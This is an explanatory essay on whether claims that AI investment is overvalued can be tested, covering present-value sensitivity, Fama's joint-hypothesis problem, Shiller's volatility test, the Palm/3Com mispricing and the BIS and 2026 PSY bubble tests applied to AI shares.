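# Can claims that AI investment is overvalued be tested?

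## What an overvaluation claim says, and why a price alone cannot test it

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. Investors buy stakes in companies that build AI systems or supply the chips and computing power behind them, and those companies spend heavily on data centers, electricity supply and research. Both kinds of investment have grown very fast since 2023. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a May 2026 survey of the debate, cites $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025. It also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply) is about $765 billion in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Revenue has grown too. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year.

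Many people say that AI companies' shares cost too much or that AI spending will never pay for itself, while others reply that the revenue justifies both. Whether evidence can settle the argument depends on what each side is claiming, and "overvalued" can refer to at least four different claims.

### Four claims under one word

An asset is overvalued if its price exceeds its fundamental value. Fundamental value is the value today of all the cash the asset will pay its owners, discounted at the yearly return investors require for holding a risky asset. This required return is called the discount rate.

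People who talk of a bubble usually mean overvaluation that lasts because buyers expect to sell at a higher price later. Overinvestment concerns real assets such as data centers, not shares. It means spending that will not earn back its cost plus the required return. A crash forecast is only a prediction that a price will fall a long way, perhaps soon.

A bubble in this sense always involves overvaluation, but otherwise the four can occur separately. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) gives a toy case of overvaluation with no bubble. A firm consists of $100 in cash, has 100 shares and will pay out $1 a share tomorrow. An investor who wrongly believes that the payment will be $2.01 buys every share at $2. The shares cost twice their value, but the buyer does not plan to resell them and the firm has built nothing. Overvaluation can also end without a crash. For example,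 an expensive share can return less than investors require for twenty years while the company's value catches up with its price.

A company can overinvest even when its shares are fairly priced. Suppose it is about to spend $10 billion on data centers that will be worth $6 billion, and investors expect this. They will already have lowered their valuation of the company by $4 billion, so the share price is correct even though the investment loses $4 billion.

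A share price can crash without having been too high, because unexpected bad news can halve even a fair price overnight. Cochrane (2013) writes in *Eugene Fama* that the theory of efficient markets holds only that prices in a competitive market should not be predictable.

A technology's success does not show that shares in its companies were fairly priced. Wang and Chen point to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when many internet companies were worth far less than their share prices implied, even though search and online shopping did become central to the economy. The same could happen with AI, so AI turning out to matter would not refute the claim that AI shares are overvalued.

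### One percentage point

The definition of fundamental value translates directly into a formula. If $D_t$ is the cash a share pays in year $t$, $E$ marks an expected value and $r$ is the required return, then the value today is

$$P = \frac{E(D_1)}{1+r} + \frac{E(D_2)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{E(D_3)}{(1+r)^3} + \dots$$

Each payment counts for less the later it arrives. In the simplest case the payments start at $D$ next year and grow at a constant rate $g$ forever. Each term is then the one before it multiplied by $(1+g)/(1+r)$, and as long as $g$ is smaller than $r$ the infinite sum collapses to

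$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

With $D = 1$, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth 1/0.03, or about 33. If growth is 6% instead, it is worth 1/0.02, or 50. A required return of 7% with growth of 5% also gives 50. A difference of one percentage point in either growth or the required return, neither of which anyone can observe, can therefore account for a price 50% higher.

The formula is this sensitive because the gap between $r$ and $g$ is small. With a wider gap, such as a required return of 12% and growth of 2%, one more point of growth raises the value only from 10 to about 11. The problem is therefore worst for the assets in the AI debate, whose value lies mostly in distant growth.

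In practice, analysts forecast cash flow year by year for a while and then add a "terminal value" for everything after that. The valuation is still sensitive to its assumptions, but much of that sensitivity moves into the terminal value. Wang and Chen list what analysts have to forecast correctly for AI infrastructure, including depreciation, power, cooling and dependence on a few customers. For companies that sell models or applications, the list includes the cost of running the models and how long customers stay.

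Many growth companies pay no dividends, which might seem to break the formula. It doesn't, provided they pay out cash eventually. The economist Robert Shiller worked through this in Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, a paper whose main result comes up below. A company that earns $I$ a year and pays all of it out is worth $I/r$. If it pays out only a fraction and reinvests the rest at the required return, its early dividends are smaller, its later ones are larger, and it is still worth $I/r$. (If the reinvested money earns less than the required return, the company is worth less than $I/r$, and that is overinvestment in the sense above.)

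### Two hypotheses in every test

An analyst who assumes a required return of 8% and growth of 5% values the share at 33, sees a price of 50 and concludes that it is overvalued. A defender of the price answers that investors now require only 7%. Both use the same price and the same earnings for next year, and they disagree only about the required return.

The economist Eugene Fama described the general form of this problem in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970). He defined an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information, and conceded that this definition is too general to test. To test it, he argued, a researcher must add a model of how investors set prices, typically a statement of the return they expect for a given risk.

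Any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to work out the right price. When the data disagree with the prediction, either the market has made a mistake or the model is bad, and we can't tell which from the data. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama 1991), a second review of the field, calls this the joint-hypothesis problem and states that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

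This problem applies to defenders of market prices as much as to critics. In 1991, Fama judged from the evidence that the predictable part of share returns came from rational changes in the returns investors required. He added that existing tests had not established this and that, because of the joint-hypothesis problem, probably no test could. Someone who says that AI shares are fairly priced also needs a model, and a price that fits it may only show that they chose its inputs to fit.

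Fama still thought the research had greatly improved economists' description of how returns behave. He thought event studies, which measure how prices respond to a particular announcement, came closest to escaping the problem. The required return over a day or two is tiny, so the choice of model for it hardly matters. But because an event study measures a change in price, it can show that a share price moved promptly after an earnings report, but not whether the price was sensible before or after.

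### Shiller's test and the reply

The economist Robert Shiller looked at how much share prices move instead of how high they are. He took American share prices from 1871 to 1979, removed inflation and the long-run growth trend, and calculated with hindsight what each year's price should have been. This hindsight price, $p^*$, is the present value of the dividends that companies went on to pay, discounted at a constant rate. It requires an assumption about dividends after 1979, which matters little for the early years.

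The actual price $p$ is supposed to be the best available forecast of $p^*$. If so, the forecast error $p^* - p$ cannot be correlated with $p$, since otherwise investors could have improved the forecast by correcting for the pattern. The variance of $p^*$ is then the variance of $p$ plus the variance of the error, and because a variance is never negative,

$$\sigma(p) \le \sigma(p^*)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In words, a good forecast moves around less than the thing it forecasts.

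The data broke this rule by a wide margin. For the Standard and Poor's index, the standard deviation of actual prices was 50.1, against 9.0 for the hindsight price $p^*$. For a modified Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Across his comparisons, Shiller found prices five to thirteen times too volatile. The Great Depression barely shows in $p^*$, because dividends dropped well below their trend in only four years of the 1930s. In *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, Anghel and Caraiani closely replicated the result and found a smaller but still strong excess in data from 1963 to 2018.

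So something in Shiller's model is false, and the obvious candidate is the constant discount rate. Shiller recognized this, but wrote that if the rate may vary without restriction, the model becomes untestable, since some series of rates will always make the formula fit. He could still calculate how much the rate would have to vary to fit the Standard and Poor's data. Its standard deviation would have to be at least 4.36 percentage points, which implies a real required return ranging from about -4% to 13.5%. He thought this was far too much variation to believe.

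John Cochrane, another finance economist, takes the opposite view. In a commentary on the 2013 Nobel lectures, Cochrane (2013) complained that Shiller was ignoring a twenty-year-old theorem that tests like his are equivalent to evidence that expected returns vary over time. On this view, prices show excess volatility because the returns investors require vary. More fundamentally, he argues that a price reflects only the product of probability and marginal utility (how much an extra dollar is worth to investors in a given situation). A payoff that investors think is 10% likely, in a situation where a dollar is worth twice as much to them as usual, has the same price as an equal payoff they think is 20% likely in ordinary times.

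Cochrane is right that the volatility result cannot prove irrationality, but Shiller's calculation still shows how much required returns must have varied for the historical prices to be rational. They must have swung by many percentage points, and anyone who defends those prices can be asked for other evidence that they did. For AI shares too, the joint-hypothesis problem makes it much harder to reject a moderately high price than an extreme one. In the example above, a one-point change in the required return or the growth rate is enough to justify a price of 50 instead of 33. Justifying a price of 200 with growth at 5% takes a required return of 5.5%. With a required return of 8%, it takes growth of 7.5% forever, which no company can manage in an economy that grows more slowly.

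Shiller also considered whether investors had rightly allowed for large events that never happened. He doubted it after a century of data, but granted that the idea relies on things nobody can observe. This possibility matters a great deal for AI, where the event would be a good one. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 a share and is otherwise worthless. Ignoring discounting, $100 is a fair price, but there is a 90% chance that it will look far too high afterwards.

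### Fama's objection to the word "bubble"

Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What's A Bubble?* (2013), Shiller said, "It's like we're different religions," and Fama said the word "bubble" "drives me nuts, frankly".

In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) takes the usual meaning of "bubble" to be an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He objects that there is no reliable evidence that price declines are predictable. In his work with Kenneth French, dividend yields never forecast a market return more than two standard errors below zero, so the negative forecasts could have been due to chance. He concludes that "bubble" is a treacherous term. Greenwood et al. (2018) respond with evidence from past price run-ups.

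Shiller defines a bubble differently. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, the published version of his own lecture, Shiller (2014) centers the definition on the epidemic spread of a story, investors' emotions and the news media. Such a bubble might well end without anyone being able to predict when, so Fama's evidence on predictability is only indirectly relevant to it.

A third meaning, the rational bubble, causes the most trouble for Fama's argument. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, points out that economists have a precise theory of such bubbles, on which Fama had never publicly commented. In this theory the price is fundamental value plus a bubble component, $P = F + B$, and rational investors will pay for the bubble component as long as they expect it to grow at the required return. Suppose the bubble component is 10, the required return is 8%, and each year the bubble has a 10% chance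 of vanishing. To compensate for that risk, it must grow to 12 in any year it survives, because 90% of 12 is 10.8, which is 8% more than 10.

An investor in this example expects the normal 8% return every year. Statistical forecasts of returns never turn negative, so the collapse is not "predictable" in Fama's sense and his test does not detect the bubble. Yet the share is overvalued from the start, and the bubble has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Engsted concludes that Fama's evidence, even if correct, counts only against irrational bubbles. He also disputes the evidence, noting that Shiller warned in January 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash, that high price-earnings ratios pointed to substantially negative returns over the following ten years.

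### Falsifiable and resolvable claims

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty long before Fama. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. But the physicist Pierre Duhem had already noticed in 1906 that an experiment tests a theory only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and everything else, so a defender can always blame one of those assumptions. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this argument.

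A defender can fairly blame an auxiliary assumption if someone can then check that assumption separately. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune about where he said it would be. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's theory. The claim that investors require a lower return than they used to may be true, but it also needs separate evidence, because the high price it is meant to explain can't be the evidence for it.

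For arguments about AI shares, whether a claim is resolvable matters as much as whether it is falsifiable. A claim is resolvable if it comes with a date, a threshold and a named source, so that anyone can tell whether it came true. Without a date, "AI shares will crash" is not falsifiable, because the crash could always come later. "AI shares will never fall by half" is falsifiable, because one such fall would refute it, but it can never be confirmed. Adding a date, a share index and a size of fall makes both claims resolvable.

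Rewording an overvaluation claim so that it can be checked often changes what is being claimed. "This index will close at least 40% below its peak before the end of 2027" is easy to check, but it is a crash forecast. Fairly priced stocks can crash, and a bubble may not have burst by the deadline. Inferring overvaluation from the outcome therefore requires further assumptions, for example that no major bad news arrived in the meantime. Reverse valuation can reduce this problem. It starts from the market price and works out what future revenue and profit would justify it, and at least the revenue can be checked later.

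Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics, and they name places where they see those dynamics, including highly valued private model developers and speculative data-center projects. They acknowledge that their framework is subject to the joint-hypothesis problem and suggest combining several kinds of evidence to reduce it. Their conclusion is more specific than most commentary, but it doesn't say when prices would fall or by how much, so it would be hard to say in 2030 whether it had been wrong.

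### A price that needed no model: Palm and 3Com

In a few cases, an observer can show that a price is wrong without estimating growth or required returns. These cases rely on the law of one price, which Lamont and Thaler state as the rule that identical goods must have identical prices. An observer can apply it as a test whenever investors can buy the same thing in two ways.

The best-known example comes from the top of the dot-com boom. 3Com, a profitable maker of computer-network equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold a small part of Palm to the public and kept 95%. It announced plans to give that stake to its own shareholders before the end of the year if the US tax authority approved. Each 3Com share would entitle its owner to about 1.525 Palm shares.

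Palm closed that day at $95.06, so the Palm shares inside one 3Com share were worth 1.525 × $95.06, or about $145. The rest of 3Com's business included more than $10 a share in cash and securities, and it could not be worth less than nothing, since share prices never go below zero. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. These prices implied a value of about -$63 a share for everything in 3Com except Palm, or roughly -$22 billion in total.

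No choice of $r$ or $g$ can justify both prices. Whatever a Palm share was worth, 1.525 Palm shares plus something else were worth at least as much as the 1.525 shares alone, so at least one of the two prices had to be wrong.

Option prices suggest that the wrong price was Palm's. A call option is a right to buy a share at a set price, and a put option is a right to sell one. Buying a call and selling a put at the same set price gives an investor nearly the same payoff as owning the share. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25, but an investor could get the equivalent through options expiring in November for about 23% less. Investors who bought Palm through options or through 3Com shares were therefore paying much less for it than those who bought Palm shares directly.

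The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* covered the mispricing the next day, but it still took 47 trading days to disappear. The textbook remedy is arbitrage, which here meant buying 100 shares of 3Com, selling 150 shares of Palm short, and waiting for the gap to close. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, and there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow. The institutions that held much of the publicly traded stock had generally agreed not to lend it at first. 3Com could not easily lend its 95% either, partly because doing so might have made the planned distribution taxable. Investors who did find shares faced reported borrowing fees as high as 35% a year, and the lender could demand the shares back at any time. Lamont and Thaler estimate from option prices that the full cost of shorting Palm from March to May came to about 14% of its price.

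As borrowed shares slowly reached the market, the gap narrowed, and it closed around the time 3Com announced a date for the distribution. By mid-July, short sellers had sold more Palm shares than were publicly trading, which is possible because a borrowed share can be lent again. From the first day's close to the day before the distribution, Palm fell 61% and 3Com fell 17%.

Shorting costs explain why nobody corrected Palm's price, but not why anyone paid it. Investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares while newspapers were reporting a cheaper way to buy them, and Lamont and Thaler see no way to explain this unless some buyers were irrational, badly uninformed or oddly motivated. They also found that in six of 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000, all six involving technology companies, the parent's remaining business clearly had a negative implied value.

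The method can show that Palm was too expensive relative to 3Com, but not whether technology shares as a whole were too expensive. It also relies on one assumption, that the distribution would go ahead, which anyone could check within the year.

A similar test for AI would need two ways to buy the same asset, and preferably a date by which their prices must converge. The ideal case would be a listed company that has promised to distribute its shares in a listed AI subsidiary to its own shareholders. A closed-end fund, which is a listed fund with a fixed number of shares, comes close if it holds only publicly traded AI shares, because anyone can add up the value of the holdings and compare it with the fund's market value. Without a date for winding up the fund, however, the difference can widen for years before it narrows. A fund that owns stakes in private AI companies provides a much weaker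 test, because the value of its holdings is an estimate, often based on the last time each company raised money. If the fund's shares trade at twice that value, either its buyers are overpaying or the estimate is out of date.

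## The Bank for International Settlements' bubble test of US shares and gold

The comparison that exposed Palm's price doesn't work for a whole stock market, because investors have no second, cheaper way to buy it. Economists who want to look for a bubble without estimating fundamental value have mostly studied how a price moves over time. On 8 December 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves the world's central banks, published an analysis of this kind by Giulio Cornelli, Marco Lombardi and Andreas Schrimpf, titled *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?*

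The Bank for International Settlements tested the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and the price of gold. It found that both had recently shown explosive behavior, meaning that they had grown at an accelerating rate instead of wandering randomly. Each had done this before, but the preceding few quarters were the only time in at least 50 years when both did it at once.

AI companies have a large weight in the S&P 500, though it is not an AI index. According to the longer BIS chapter that contains the analysis, *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025), seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up nearly 35% of the index's value, up from about 20% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

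Cornelli, Lombardi and Schrimpf wrote that identifying a bubble "remains an open question" and, like Fama, saw no reliable evidence that price declines are predictable. The heading of their chart describes US shares and gold only as "at risk of being in a bubble".

### How the test works

The Bank for International Settlements used the standard statistical test for bubbles, which economists call the PSY test after its inventors, Phillips, Shi and Yu. Their 2013 paper, *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, set out the method and appeared in a journal in 2015.

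The idea comes from the theory of rational bubbles, in which the bubble component grows at the required return, so a price that contains such a component should eventually grow explosively. A price without a bubble should move roughly as its dividends do, and dividends look more like a random walk, a series whose next change cannot be predicted from its current level. The test tries to tell the two patterns apart with a simple regression:

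$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the price (or the price divided by dividends) in period $t$, $\Delta y_t$ is its change since the previous period, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable remainder. Researchers often add a few earlier changes in $y$ to the right-hand side to allow for short-run momentum.

If $\rho$ is zero, the level of the price does not affect its next change, and the series is a random walk. If $\rho$ is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If it is positive, a higher price leads to a larger rise. With $\mu = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for example, a price of 100 rises by 10, then by 11, then by 12.1. Because an estimate of $\rho$ is never exactly zero, the test divides it by its standard error, and a large positive result is evidence of explosive growth.

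Suppose that a share index has these price-dividend ratios over fifteen years (the numbers are invented):

20, 21, 20, 22, 25, 30, 38, 24, 23, 24, 23, 25, 28, 33, 41

The fifteen values contain a boom, a crash and then a second boom with the same shape as the first. A regression on all of them detects neither boom. It gives $\rho = -0.27$ and a test statistic of about -1, because the drop from 38 to 24 makes high ratios appear to fall back. A regression that starts at the ninth value, after the crash, gives $\rho = 0.74$ and a statistic of 4.3.

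This is why Phillips and his coauthors repeat the regression over many windows. They fix the end date, try every start date that leaves a minimum number of observations, and keep the largest statistic. Then they move the end date forward by one period and repeat. In the invented series, with at least five changes in each window, the largest statistic is 2.0 for windows that end at the sixth value, 4.3 at the seventh, and negative at the eighth, when the crash comes. For windows that end at the last three values, it is 0.2, 2.0 and 4.3.

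This produces one statistic for each date, and the BIS plotted that series. The largest value in the series is the GSADF statistic, which researchers use to decide whether there was any explosive period.

The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so ordinary statistical tables don't apply. Instead, researchers simulate thousands of random walks of the same length as the real data, run the procedure on each one, and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed, called the 95% critical value. For the S&P 500's monthly price-dividend ratio from 1871 to 2010, Phillips and colleagues calculated a critical value of 2.80 for the GSADF statistic. The actual statistic was 4.21.

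An episode's estimated start is the first date whose statistic exceeds its critical value, and its end is the first later date whose statistic falls back below. Researchers usually also require a minimum duration, to exclude brief spikes. If the critical value in the invented series were 3, the first episode would start at the seventh value and end at the eighth, and the second would start at the fifteenth. By then the ratio has climbed from 23 to 41, so the test can detect a boom only after much of it has happened. The dates also depend on the researcher's choices. *Green bubbles* (2024), a paper on detecting bubbles, warns that the frequency of the data can strongly affect them.

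Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A central bank that runs the test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm over two years if the months were independent. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Phillips and Shi (2018), in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets*, offer a correction that sets the false-alarm rate for a whole period, such as two years, and also allows for changes in volatility. The BIS authors cite this work for their test but don't say whether they applied the correction.

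### What a rejection rules out

When the statistic exceeds its critical value, the test rejects the hypothesis that the series was a random walk with at most a slight upward drift. Anyone with the same data can check this result, but it doesn't show that the price was above fundamental value.

An accelerating price may reflect accelerating cash flows rather than a bubble. Phillips and his coauthors guard against this by testing the ratio of price to dividends, which stays flat if the price rises only as fast as dividends do. The BIS authors describe a test of the price itself, and say that statistical approaches like theirs set fundamentals aside. Gold pays no dividends, so it has no such ratio. For shares, I expect the omission to matter, because the BIS chapter reports that solid earnings growth helped drive the rise in the seven large technology stocks, unlike in the dot-com boom.

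The authors also don't say whether they tested the price in dollars or its logarithm. An index that gains a steady 7% a year rises by more dollars each year, which can look explosive in the regression, while its logarithm rises in a straight line.

A falling required return could also explain accelerating prices without a bubble. In the earlier example of a share with 5% growth, a fall in the required return from 8% to 7% raised the price from 33 to 50. A further fall to 6% would raise it to 100. The price accelerates as the required return falls in equal steps, yet it always equals fundamental value. Phillips and his coauthors acknowledge this problem, citing a 2011 result by Phillips and Yu that a changing discount rate can cause temporary explosive behavior. They often write of "exuberance", which they say may be rational or irrational. So the joint-hypothesis problem remains, even though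 the test never calculates a fundamental value.

The test can also respond to a crash. Suppose a price goes 100, 98, 94, 86. The falls get larger as the price gets lower, so the regression gives a positive $\rho$, as it does in a boom. Phillips and Shi ran the test on the S&P 500 from 1973 to 2018, and the dates it flagged cover two bubble episodes and one crisis, from October 2008 to February 2009. An investor who bought the index at the end of that crisis signal would have gained about 20% a year over the next five years, before dividends. Anyone reading the statistic therefore has to check whether the price was rising or falling.

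A statistic below the critical value should count as some evidence against a bubble, but how much depends on the length of the data. Phillips and colleagues simulated prices with bubbles that repeatedly grow and collapse. The test detected explosive behavior in 97.7% of the simulations with 400 months of data, but in only 55.6% of those with 100 months. Many AI companies have been listed for less than 100 months, so a negative result for one of them would be weak evidence. The test may also detect bubbles that don't exist, particularly during technology booms, when prices may accelerate for good reasons.

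### Does a high reading predict low returns?

The BIS analysis does include some evidence that its signal contains information about later returns. A second chart plots the test statistic against the yearly return over the following five years for gold and the S&P 500, using only dates when the statistic was above the 95% critical value. The analysis concludes that high values are typically followed by "periods of negative or subdued returns".

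This is the most useful part of the analysis for testing an overvaluation claim, because overvaluation should lead to low returns. But the chart contains far less information than it would if its points were independent. Two five-year returns that start a month apart share 59 of their 60 months, and the points cluster because the statistic stays high for months or years during a single boom.

The BIS chart starts in the mid-1970s. Over nearly the same period, Phillips and Shi found only two booms in American shares, the dot-com boom and one of about three flagged months in 1986 and 1987. For gold, the BIS names one episode, which ended in 1980. The BIS's data and settings may differ somewhat from those of Phillips and Shi, but even with a couple of extra episodes for gold, the chart would be based on about five independent cases. I don't think five cases can support a numerical forecast.

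Returns also varied widely within a single episode. Phillips and Shi's dates for the dot-com boom begin in January 1996. Someone who bought the S&P 500 at the end of that month gained about 16.5% a year over the next five years, before dividends, while someone who bought in August 2000 lost about 4% a year. The signal was on in both months. If the chart is right, the height of the statistic distinguishes the two months, but then the evidence for shares comes mostly from the later part of one boom.

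The BIS authors also write that the test "has reliably detected past bubbles". This claim is hard to refute because there is no agreed list of bubbles to compare the signals with. People usually call a boom a bubble because a crash followed it. Phillips and his coauthors found seven episodes after 1900 that lasted at least six months. These include the run-up to the 1929 crash and the dot-com boom, but also the boom of 1954 to 1956. After that boom, the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth to a low near 39, still well above its level of about 31 when the signal began. Counting 1954 as a successful detection therefore requires some other reason to think that shares were overvalued then.

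The BIS analysis doesn't predict when prices will fall or by how much. It states that the test provides no information on when a bubble may burst, and that investors who join in could still profit in the meantime. This is honest, but it also means the warning can't be proved wrong on any particular day. The closest thing to a deadline is the five-year horizon of the second chart.

That horizon is enough to make a claim that can be checked, although the paper doesn't make one. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,850 when the paper was published. If "subdued" means a gain of less than 3% a year before dividends, the index should be below about 7,940 in early December 2030. Growth of 7% a year, close to the index's long-run average, would take it to about 9,600, which would clearly contradict the pattern in the chart. An index at 6,000 would fit the pattern but wouldn't prove that shares were overvalued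 in 2025, since later bad news could have caused the fall.

### Gold, silver and shares in 2026

Precious metals fell first. Silver doubled over 2025 and rose by more than 50% in January 2026, then lost about 30% in a single day at the end of that month. Gold followed a similar but milder path. The BIS's *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush*, published on 16 March 2026, cites the December analysis and reports that the crash seemed to coincide with changed expectations about the dollar and interest rates, but was "hard to square with broader changes in fundamentals".

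The March analysis explains the speed of the fall by who owned the metals and how they had paid for them. Small investors had been the main source of money flowing into gold and silver funds, while institutions held steady or sold. Some of these funds were leveraged, meaning they promised a multiple of the metal's daily price change. For example, a fund with $100 of investors' money that promises twice the daily change in silver holds $200 of exposure. If silver falls by 30%, the exposure shrinks to $140 and the investors' money to $40. The fund now needs only $80 of exposure, so it has to sell $60 worth while the price is already collapsing. Other investors had borrowed to buy silver futures and had to sell when exchanges demanded more collateral.

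The December test covered gold and the S&P 500 but not silver, which had the spectacular crash, so this doesn't count as a success for the test. Other evidence in the December analysis did better. The analysis also reported that small investors were pouring money into gold, and that exchange-traded funds holding gold had been trading above the value of their holdings since the start of 2025. Like the Palm case, the fund premium compares two prices of the same thing, so it needs no model. The average premium was less than 1%, however, so it showed unusually strong buying but not how far gold itself was from a sensible price.

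Gold fell on and off for much of 2026. On 17 November it was rallying from a 13-month low, according to the bullion dealer BullionVault in *Gold and Silver Rally as Nvidia, Deutsche Bank Scandals Hit Equities* (2026). That low was below the price when the BIS published its test in December 2025, so anyone who took the test's signal as a warning about gold had been right so far.

It is harder to say whether they were right because of a bubble. Gold pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when investors expect higher interest rates. BullionVault's *Gold and Silver Rise Again with Stocks as AI Bubble Doubts Spread* (2026) reported that gold and silver rose in August as traders reduced their bets on a rate increase by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. That suggests that interest rates explain part of gold's movements in 2026. But Tett (2026), in *Gold has taken a turn for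 the weird*, argues that gold's usual relationships with interest rates and share prices have broken down. If so, nobody currently has a good model of what gold should cost, and its fall is weak evidence about whether it was overvalued.

American shares rose instead. On 6 October 2026 the S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time, about 14% higher than when the BIS published its test. Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, attributes the rise to a narrow rally in AI shares. An investor who had sold in December because of the signal would have missed that gain. The index fell in November and closed at 7,297 on 4 December (Yardeni, 2026, *Desperately Seeking Santa*). That was still about 7% above its level a year earlier, with four years of the five-year horizon left.

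## Two 2026 tests of AI shares that reach different verdicts

The Bank for International Settlements left open whether growing profits explained the rise in share prices and whether changes in volatility had distorted its test. Two 2026 papers each modify the standard test to address one of these problems and apply it to AI shares. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, estimate how much of the price technological progress explains, subtract that amount, and run the PSY test on the remainder. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjust the test for shifting volatility and apply it mainly to individual companies.

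Chen and colleagues find no explosive behavior left over in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. Sarkar and Wells report ongoing bubbles in Alphabet (Google's parent company), the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron. Neither paper finds a bubble during the AI years in the Nasdaq Composite, a share index that technology companies dominate, so their disagreement is about individual companies, and partly about what "bubble" means. Sarkar and Wells call a stretch of explosive behavior a bubble, whether or not the price exceeds fundamental value.

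### How a technology boom can look like a bubble

Chen and colleagues add a temporary rise in dividend growth to the usual present-value formula. Dividends normally grow at a steady rate, but a new technology raises that rate for some years, at first by more each year and then by less, until the technology has spread through the economy. On a chart, the extra growth forms a hump. Investors expect this growth, so the share price reflects its value before the extra dividends are paid.

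A simplified example shows why the price then accelerates. The familiar share, with a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, has ordinary dividends worth 33.3 times next year's payment. Suppose a new technology will raise dividends, but only from ten years on, and that this is worth another 16.7 times that payment today. The share then costs 50 times next year's dividend. The extra part pays nothing for the next decade, so its value has to grow by the full 8% a year, while the value of the ordinary part grows by 5%. The ratio of the price to next year's dividend rises slightly faster each year, reaching 52.5 after five years and 55.4 after ten. Once the extra dividends arrive, the ratio falls, eventually to 33.3. A chart of the ratio would show a boom and a collapse, even though the share was worth its price throughout.

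The value of dividends still ten years away therefore grows at the same average rate as a rational bubble. No one can tell the two apart from the price until the dividends are either paid or not.

In the paper's notation the logarithm of fundamental value is

$$f_t = d_t + C + \mathcal{T}_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \rho^j \, \delta_{t+1+j}$$

where $d_t$ is the logarithm of the dividend, $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the extra dividend growth in each period and $\rho$ is a discount factor of about 0.97 a year for American shares. Before the extra growth begins, $\mathcal{T}_t$ rises by a factor of $1/\rho$ each year, or about 3%.

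Chen and colleagues then simulated bubble-free prices from this model, with its parameters set to match American shares since the Second World War. They set the PSY test to give a false alarm 5% of the time. It detected explosive behavior in 93% of the samples when applied to prices with the linear trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the price-dividend ratio. Subtracting the true technology component brought false detections back to the intended rate. In another simulation, they combined a real bubble with a technology boom. The unadjusted test signalled a bubble too early, while only the technology was at work, but the adjusted test gave no signal until the bubble began.

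This is good evidence that the PSY test can mistake technology adoption for a bubble, and it directly affects the BIS finding. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to real shares, for two reasons.

The model leaves out most of what moves real price-dividend ratios. Without the technology, the ratio in the model would be constant, so even a modest hump stands out. In a variant where investors learn only gradually how much the technology will add, the false detection rate for the ratio was between 10.4% and 29.0%, which is still too high but far below 100%. The rate rose with investors' initial uncertainty.

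The other reason is that prices rose too fast. An investor's return is the price gain plus the dividend, so in the basic model a boost that everyone foresees can't make the price grow faster than the required return. If that return is 8%, the price can rise by at most about 8% a year on average. The Nasdaq Composite nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, or roughly 30% a year. Most of that rise must have come from unexpected good news, a fall in the return investors required, or a bubble. The hump in dividends can't account for the AI rally unless investors kept discovering that it was larger than they had thought.

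### Subtracting the technology

To apply the idea to actual prices, Chen and colleagues estimate the technology component from three measures for the whole American economy: investment in information technology (IT), the number of patents granted, and total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. They first estimate how the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite moved with these measures during a training period in which they assume there was no bubble. They then apply the same coefficients to later values of the measures to predict the price for each later month, and run the PSY test on the gap between the actual and predicted prices.

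For the dot-com boom, the training period is 1975 to 1990. The prediction stays close to the index from 1995 to 1997, and the index pulls away from about 1998. On the unadjusted index, the PSY test flags May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000. On the gap between the index and the prediction, it flags only December 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the crash. The authors interpret this as a boom that technology justified for most of its duration but that became more speculative at the end.

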